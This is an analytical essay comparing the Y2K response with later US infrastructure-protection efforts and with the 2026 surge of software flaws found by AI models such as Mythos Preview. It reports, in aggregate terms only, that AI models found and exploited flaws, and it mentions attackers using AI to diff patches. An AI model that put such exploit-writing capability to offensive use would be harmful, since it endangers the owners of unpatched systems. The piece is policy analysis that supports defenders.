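Since the President's Council began work, people have twice tried to apply the Y2K approach to another computer problem, or urged others to. In 1998 the US government set out to protect the country's infrastructure from cyberattack while its staff were still repairing dates. In 2026 AI models began finding security flaws in ordinary software faster than its owners could repair them, and within days security experts were comparing the situation with Y2K. Unlike Y2K, both problems involved attackers and had no fixed deadline.

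### A five-year goal

In May 1998 President Clinton signed Presidential Decision Directive 63, which gave the country five years to develop the ability to protect critical infrastructure, such as electricity, telephones, banking and transport, from deliberate attack. The National Academies study quotes his intention to "swiftly eliminate any significant vulnerability" to physical or cyber attack.

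The new arrangements resembled the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion, which Clinton had created three months earlier. The chairman of the Senate's Y2K committee asked GAO what the security effort could learn from Y2K, and GAO answered in *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (1999), which the table draws on.

| Part of the Y2K effort | What infrastructure protection had by October 1999 |
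|---|---|
| A council with a member from every department, chaired by an Assistant to the President | A coordinating group with fewer agencies and less visibility, and a national coordinator who reported through the national security adviser |
| More than 25 working groups for different industries | A similar list of industries with lead agencies, and plans for a 30-member council of business leaders |
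| Quarterly progress reports to OMB, and grades from Congress | No regular reports, though experts had commented on protection plans from 21 agencies |
| Standard guides to planning and testing | Two GAO guides to managing security and assessing risk |
| $3.35 billion in emergency money | No equivalent |
| A centre to collect reports during the rollover | An FBI centre to coordinate the investigation of attacks |

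The government had copied Y2K's committees but not its progress reports or funding. Fifteen months after Clinton signed the directive, officials still expected to need another two months to finish the national plan it required, and the plan came out in January 2000. GAO warned that until somebody ranked the risks, agencies could not tell which systems to protect first. Y2K managers had ranked systems partly by when each would first fail, but there was no such date for a system that might be attacked.

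GAO drew eight lessons from Y2K. Five concerned people and organisation: interested leaders in Congress and the White House, skilled staff, standard guidance, working relations with private companies, and regular checks on progress. The others were to understand which operations depend on computers, to have one place collect incident reports, and to manage computers properly in the first place. GAO made no recommendations, because the rollover was still three months away.

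It also acknowledged that the two problems differed. Infrastructure protection would never end, and the risks and the ways of reducing them would keep changing, so agencies would have to repeat the inventories they had made once for Y2K. Private companies ran most of the infrastructure, and nobody had settled how far the government should go in making them protect it, or how to balance security against privacy.

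### Security without a deadline

People who knew Y2K well disagreed about whether security work needed a similar emergency fund. John Koskinen, who chaired the President's Council, told GAO that the Y2K fund had let agencies pay for repairs they discovered late. Security work had no known completion date, so he thought agencies could plan for it in their ordinary budgets. The official who chaired the federal computing chiefs' subcommittee on infrastructure protection expected serious problems without such a fund. Koskinen was right that an ongoing cost belongs in the ordinary budget, but budget offices can easily cut security spending when there is no deadline.

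At a government seminar in the spring of 1999, Mark Fabro of Secure Computing, a company that sold security products, said there had been "no progress" on the directive, partly because agencies had moved their computer staff to Y2K date repairs. Route Fifty's *Agencies say security is a bigger task than Y2K* reports that another vendor saw a benefit in the Y2K work, since the search for dates had shown agencies what was on their networks. An unnamed Transportation Department official said the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was forming a security council like the White House's Y2K council. The official described security as an endless race against hackers, whereas Y2K had a firm deadline.

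Bruce McConnell, who had directed the International Y2K Cooperation Center, made a similar contrast in March 2000. He said that the Y2K problem had been fairly clear, but that with security "there's no deadline" and no obvious method. Route Fifty's *Agencies face a range of new challenges in protecting their systems* also quotes his view that nobody can sell security by itself and that it has to be part of something else people want, such as online shopping. An Education Department official said that senior managers knew about the security problem but nobody had made a business case for spending on it. The auditors had made that case for Y2K in their letters, helped by a date that everyone knew.

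The cost of an attack was harder to show to a board. Companies disliked admitting to break-ins, so nobody had good totals. The CERT Coordination Center handled 1,334 incidents in all of 1993 and 4,398 in the first half of 1999, but the internet had also grown enormously. The Treasury's security manager complained in Route Fifty that his department could not find the money to look for its weaknesses, let alone fix them.

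Some of those weaknesses were already known. In February 1998 attackers targeted Defense Department servers through a well-known flaw in the Solaris operating system, while the department was preparing for possible military operations against Iraq. GAO reports that 22 of the largest federal agencies had significant security weaknesses in 1999. The owner of a system with a flaw like the one in Solaris could look up the cause, repair it and test the repair, much as with a date fault. But the owner then had to do the same for the next flaw, and an attacker needed only one flaw that the owner had missed.

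### Grading security

The report cards did carry over. Stephen Horn, the congressman whose subcommittee had graded agencies on Y2K, began preparing to grade them on security as soon as the rollover passed. His staff found it much harder to decide what to measure. A spokesman told Route Fifty that Y2K "was an event" and security "an hourly challenge".

The House gave the government as a whole a D-minus for computer security in 2000 and an F in both 2001 and 2002. Over a similar length of time before the rollover, agencies had raised the share of mission-critical systems ready for 2000 from 21% to 99.9%. Both sets of figures embarrassed the people responsible, so embarrassment alone was evidently not enough. An agency manager could finish a Y2K repair and report it once, but a manager who improved security still faced new weaknesses the following year, and the graders could raise their standards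 as they learned more.

### What the Air Force and RAND found

Many of the Air Force's Y2K staff saw security as the obvious next use for what they had learned, but the National Academies found "little actual transfer". During Y2K the Air Force had learned to treat a computer problem as a matter for everyone who depended on the computers. It then gave infrastructure protection to its communications staff, who, according to one officer, had to fight the same battles again.

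The inventory of systems, one of the most useful products of the Y2K work, was also at risk. An information warfare specialist warned that it could go out of date very quickly without money to maintain it. An outdated list did little harm for Y2K purposes after January 2000, but it remained a problem for security because an attacker might find a server missing from it.

According to the study, backup plans were the part of the Y2K work most clearly relevant to later risks. It recommended stricter plans and a permanent office to coordinate computer risk across the Air Force. It also raised the question of why complex systems don't fail more often, which people worried about attacks seldom asked. Most units still practised working with paper forms every quarter, and redundancy had probably absorbed some Y2K errors. An attacker would have to overcome the same redundancy.

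Mussington, who studied Y2K for RAND through interviews and a workshop with people from industry and government, thought that protecting infrastructure would take new research. He concluded that systems were becoming more complex, and therefore more vulnerable, much faster than the methods for understanding them were improving, and that criminals, terrorists and foreign governments could exploit the vulnerabilities. He recommended collecting real data and building models of these systems, whereas in 1999 people had known what to repair without a research programme.

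### Where things stood in 2003

The five years ended in May 2003. That January, a self-spreading program called Slammer had exploited a flaw in Microsoft's database software and put many of Bank of America's cash machines out of service. Microsoft had published a fix six months earlier. Also in January, GAO, which had listed federal computer security as a high-risk area since 1997, extended that listing to the systems that run the nation's infrastructure. In December, the House raised the government's security grade to a D, and President Bush replaced Clinton's directive with his own.

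The country had plainly not eliminated every significant vulnerability. It is harder to say how far it fell short, because nobody had counted the vulnerabilities in 1998 and attackers had since improved. Agencies may have been better protected in 2003 than in 1998 but still in more danger.

The most durable results came from bringing together companies in the same industry. In 1999 banks responded to the directive by founding a centre to share information about attacks, and it still operates. Members learn of attacks on other banks that may soon reach their own systems, and they can keep the shared information from the attackers. The centre can run without an end date, and its members want to avoid losses of their own. The parts of the effort that depended on measuring progress towards an end point, such as the report cards, achieved much less.

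### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was far better than earlier ones at finding flaws in software and writing programs to exploit them. Anthropic did not release the model to the public, but it gave access through Project Glasswing to selected companies and to the maintainers of important open-source software, so that they could repair flaws before attackers had similar models.

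In this episode, AI found faults in ordinary software such as operating systems and web browsers. This was not a correlated AI failure, because the AI models were not failing together, but it is the most recent problem that people have widely compared with Y2K.

*Anthropic's Mythos is Here* (Mogull, 2026) describes the abilities of Anthropic's Mythos Preview model for the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group where Mogull is chief analyst. In Anthropic's tests, the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser, including a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, a system known for its security. In a test using the Firefox browser, Mythos Preview wrote 181 working exploits, while Anthropic's earlier model Opus 4.6 had written two in several hundred attempts. Engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to look for flaws overnight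 and had working exploits in the morning.

Mogull considered this a "Y2K-level moment". He wrote that people had managed Y2K because they treated it as a shared problem with a hard deadline and put national resources behind it, and he wanted the same for software flaws. He warned against relying on Glasswing alone. A repair does not help an organisation that cannot install it or does not know it runs the program, and many old home routers will never get updates. He advised organisations to inventory their software first, then install repairs faster, and then divide their networks so that a break-in could not spread.

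In *Y2K 2.0*, the technology writer Dash (2026) thought the comparison held only in part. Every organisation would have to update its systems at once, as in 1999, but this time nobody knew which systems had the fault or when the deadline would fall. He doubted that the US government could coordinate the work, because it had cut the agencies that might have led it. He expected companies, universities, local governments and individual experts to have to do it themselves. He was especially worried about the volunteers who maintain open-source software, who were already sorting through many poor AI-written contributions and would now have to pick out the genuine security fixes.

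The time available was short. OpenAI launched a similar programme for trusted partners on 7 May, a month after Anthropic's announcement, and said that two of its own models could do advanced security work. In June, *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (Schneier, 2026) publicised an article by Melissa Hathaway, a former White House cybersecurity official. She called for governments, software companies and infrastructure operators to coordinate repairs nationally and internationally, much as Koskinen's council had done. One reader of Schneier's post questioned the article's estimate that the repairs would take 12 to 24 months, because it did not explain where the figure came from.

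### More than 100,000 flaws

Organisations that find a security flaw in widely used software normally report it to a public catalogue, which assigns it a number. The company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 entries for 2026 by the afternoon of 13 November, according to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026). Another tracker had 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. The monthly figures below come from Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026), which dates each flaw by when it entered the catalogue, not when somebody found it. The last column combines the catalogue's two most serious grades.

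| Month | Flaws published in 2025 | Flaws published in 2026 | High or critical flaws in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 4,249 | 4,275 | 2,035 |
| April | 4,028 | 5,649 | 2,561 |
| July | 3,725 | 9,756 | 5,421 |
| October | 4,235 | 17,001 | 8,492 |
| November | 3,009 | 17,223 | 7,995 |

Forecasters had not ruled this out, but they could not have given a number to plan for. In February the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, an international association, predicted more than 50,000 flaws for the year. The top of its 90% range was close to 118,000, according to Computer Weekly's *CVE volumes may plausibly reach 100,000 this year* (2026).

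Glasswing accounts for little of the published total. VulnCheck credited Anthropic with 442 catalogue entries by 9 November, about 0.5% of the year's flaws. But a VulnCheck researcher told reporters that AI-assisted searching caused most of the increase. Anthropic said in May that Mythos Preview had found more than 10,000 serious bugs. The two counts can both be right, because finders often keep a flaw secret until someone has repaired it, and other organisations may have received the credit. The other AI-assisted finds came from many researchers and companies searching code with their own tools.

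According to VulnCheck, attackers use about 1.4% of flaws, and that share has stayed steady. If so, the number of flaws they use has roughly doubled along with the total. Google's researchers counted far fewer, 141 in the first eight months of 2026 compared with 127 in all of 2025 (Greig, 2026, *Google*, The Record). The two groups must define use differently, but both found an increase.

An owner who knew which flaws attackers would choose could ignore the great majority of them. The Air Force could safely have ignored its refrigerators in 1999 for a similar reason, but once somebody had checked a refrigerator, the result stayed true. A flaw that nobody uses today may become dangerous next week if an attacker decides to use it.

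### Repairs by the hundred

Microsoft issues its security repairs once a month. Its July 2026 release covered 622 flaws, two of which attackers were already using, and there were another 427 in the software underlying its Edge browser (Ullrich, 2026, *Microsoft Patch Tuesday July 2026*). By October the monthly figure was about 1,400, up from about 170 a year earlier (Stanciuc, 2026, *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes*). Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors to repair the bugs that Mythos Preview had found (Hendrix and Faler, 2026, *Bugmageddon?*).

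The use of contractors resembled the Y2K effort, but Y2K repairs became cheap once automated tools could do much of the work. In 2026, AI made flaws much cheaper to find, but each one still needed its own repair. Arun Sundararajan, a professor at New York University, told ABC News that detection had improved dramatically without a correction system "that's equally sped up". Justin Cappos, a security researcher at the same university, said that AI was not yet as good at repairing bugs as at exploiting them.

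Google's researchers found that attackers were also getting better at using AI to compare the old and new versions of a program and work out which flaw a patch had fixed. This shortens the time owners have between a patch's release and the first attacks.

This changes the calculation an owner makes before installing a patch. Suppose a new patch has a 2% chance of breaking a bank's system, ten days of testing would reduce that chance to 0.5%, and a break-in and a breakdown would cost the bank the same. If attackers have a 0.1% chance of getting through the open flaw on any day, ten days of testing add about 1 percentage point of break-in risk and remove 1.5 points of breakdown risk, so the bank should test first. If the daily chance rises to 0.5%, testing adds almost 5 points, and the bank should install the patch at once and accept the 2% chance of a breakdown. These figures are invented,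 but they show why sensible managers might stop testing properly when attackers speed up. Before 2000, a manager could spend ten days testing a repair at no risk, provided the testing ended before the rollover.

A 2% risk of a breakdown is small for one patch, but with 20 such patches in a month, the chance of at least one breakdown is about a third (1 − 0.98^20).

### The outages of November 2026

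Between 11 and 17 November, an unusual number of large American organisations had failures. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026), published by the Associated Press, collects most of the explanations. *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (ABC News, 2026) describes what happened at the FAA.

| Date | What failed | Explanation |
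|---|---|---|
| 11 November | Microsoft's email and office services, worldwide | A hidden defect in a network fix that the company had begun installing in the summer |
| 13 November | The FAA's network, which stopped flights across the country for more than four hours | Work to replace copper wire with fibre-optic cable flooded an older system with data |
| 16 November | Payments at JPMorgan Chase, with delays at other banks | A software bug that affected the bank's hardware |
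| 17 November | Apple's App Store, music and support services | An internal update |
| 17 November | A classified network at the National Security Agency (NSA) | Scheduled maintenance, according to the agency |

US officials said they had no evidence of a link between the outages or of a cyberattack. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told the House on 18 November that they were separate failures "associated with maintenance and technical changes". Microsoft said AI had not caused its outage. A cyberattack that breached an unclassified CIA system came to light a week later, but the reports did not connect it with the outages.

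Hurried patching seems to explain some of the failures. In October, AI helped find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language used by a large share of the world's websites, and the authorities urged owners to update quickly. Clayton told Fox News that some systems did "not come back up" after this patching, and that this had happened at the NSA. Stanciuc cites a report in The Washington Sun that Wall Street executives and the NSA privately gave members of Congress the same explanation for the outages generally. That report relies on three unnamed people, and JPMorgan Chase publicly mentioned only a bug.

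The evidence is weaker for the others. Microsoft did not say what its summer network fix was for. The FAA was replacing cables, which is unrelated to flaws found by AI. Vasant Dhar, a professor of data science at New York University, complained to ABC News that nobody had fully explained anything. Some of the clustering may also be due to chance and to reporters looking for more outages after the first two.

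Even if the rush to patch contributed to several outages, the officials could be right that the failures were separate. Two banks that each install a poor repair in the same week have different failures for a related reason. Under the definition of common cause that applies to AI systems, the pressure to repair quickly would be their common cause. The Pentagon's mistaken satellite repair was a comparable failure, but its staff could have tested the repair in December 1999 without leaving the system open to an enemy in the meantime.

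### Will the flood end?

Y2K coordinators could promise recruits that the work would end. How much of their approach could work on the 2026 flood depends partly on whether the flood will end too.

Clive Robinson, a regular commenter on Schneier's blog, expected the workload to be very large at first but soon fall to a much lower level. He argued that AI was mostly finding variations on mistakes that programmers already understood and that companies had put off correcting for decades. On this view the old flaws are a backlog, as the two-digit years were. Some evidence supports this. According to Hendrix and Faler, Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, saw signs in early November that the flood of AI-prompted patches had peaked. In Epoch AI's counts, the monthly total grew by 22% in September and 14% in October but by only 1% in November, and the number of high or critical flaws fell.

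One flat month is not much evidence. Better models could find flaws that today's models miss, and programmers are still making the same mistakes in some new software. Jason Clinton, a deputy security chief at Anthropic, reportedly predicted in mid-November that a larger wave was a few months away and that there would not be time to repair critical infrastructure. He may know what the next models can do, but he also works for a company that sells them.

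Even if the backlog of flaws is finite, nobody knows what share of it remains. OMB could report in May 1998 that 40% of mission-critical systems were ready because agencies had first listed all of them. The catalogue of flaws includes only those found so far, so a manager who repairs 1,000 in a month when researchers publish 17,000 more cannot tell whether the work is nearly done.

Mythos Preview's results also gave some reason to think that owners can reduce the danger without finding every flaw. It found a number of flaws in the Linux kernel that an attacker could trigger remotely, but after several thousand scans it had not exploited any of them remotely. Mogull wrote that protections added over the years had stopped it, although it did get past weaker internal barriers. Such protections work even against flaws that nobody has discovered.

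### Which features each case had

| Feature of Y2K | Infrastructure protection, 1998–2003 | AI-found flaws, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed date | Absent. Clinton chose the 2003 goal, and nothing would fail on that day | Absent. People could only guess when attackers would have equally good models |
| Understood cause | Partly present. Attackers used many known flaws, but new ones kept appearing | Partly present. Programmers understand a flaw once AI has found it, but each is different |
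| Testable repairs | Partly present. Owners could retest a known attack but could not show that a network was secure | Partly present. Makers can repeat the attack, but owners in a hurry may not check what else a patch breaks |
| No opponent | Absent | Absent |
| Owners who can repair and who bear the loss | Partly present. Companies ran their own systems but struggled to justify the cost | Partly present. Owners install patches that somebody else must write |

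The coordination that worked in 2026 was mostly the sharing of repairs. One company's patch still reaches everyone who runs its software, as a supplier's correction did in 1999, and the public catalogue serves a similar purpose to the medical equipment list. On 17 November, after a security company used AI to help find a serious flaw in the programming language Java, US cyber authorities told organisations to install the maker's update. Such warnings existed long before 2026 and need no deadline, but attackers can read them too.

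Glasswing handled the opponent better by limiting who could use the model and when. But most owners had to wait for the selected companies to finish, much as outsiders have to wait for access to the attack collections that AI security contests keep private. The decision was also made by a company, and Dash thought it was lucky that the leading developer was relatively careful. He expected most of its competitors to be more reckless and to choose whom to protect according to their own interests.

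Mogull and Hathaway wanted a national effort with resources to match, but less had come of that by November. British officials had told organisations in May to prepare for a wave of patches, and members of the US Congress began to respond after the outages. But banks and agencies appear to have been patching mostly at their own pace, each afraid of being the last. Some government staff also thought that the alarming names did harm. Lindsey Cerkovnik, then a senior official at the US cybersecurity agency, said in August that people find it harder to act on a threat when its name makes it sound unsolvable. Koskinen had worked hard to keep Y2K from sounding unsolvable, which was easier because the problem had an end date.

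### How much two cases can settle

Both efforts did worse than Y2K, but two cases are only weak evidence that the approach needs the features they lacked. Neither infrastructure protection nor the response to the AI-found flaws had a fixed date, both faced opponents, and each had the other three Y2K features in part. We can't tell from these cases which of the two differences mattered, because either one alone could explain why both efforts struggled.

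The infrastructure effort also had far less money than the Y2K effort, and it began when agencies had already assigned their best people to date repairs. The attacks of 11 September 2001 then changed what the government wanted from it. A critic could blame its poor grades on the budget instead of the nature of the problem, although the budget was small partly because there was no deadline. The 2026 effort is hard to judge because it is only eight months old. Eight months after Clinton created the Y2K council, agencies reported only about half of their mission-critical systems ready, and a critic could have called that a failure too.

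These two cases were chosen because they resembled Y2K, and both are mainly American. Nobody tried either effort without coordination, so the benefit of coordination is as hard to measure as it was for Y2K.

The cases are better evidence about particular parts of the coordination, because we can see the reasons as well as the results. Horn's staff explained why security was hard to grade, and the grades then failed to drive improvement as the Y2K figures had. The banks' information centre outlasted the directive that prompted it. The move to post-quantum encryption may eventually help separate the effects of the two missing features, because it has an opponent but also has deadlines set by the US government.
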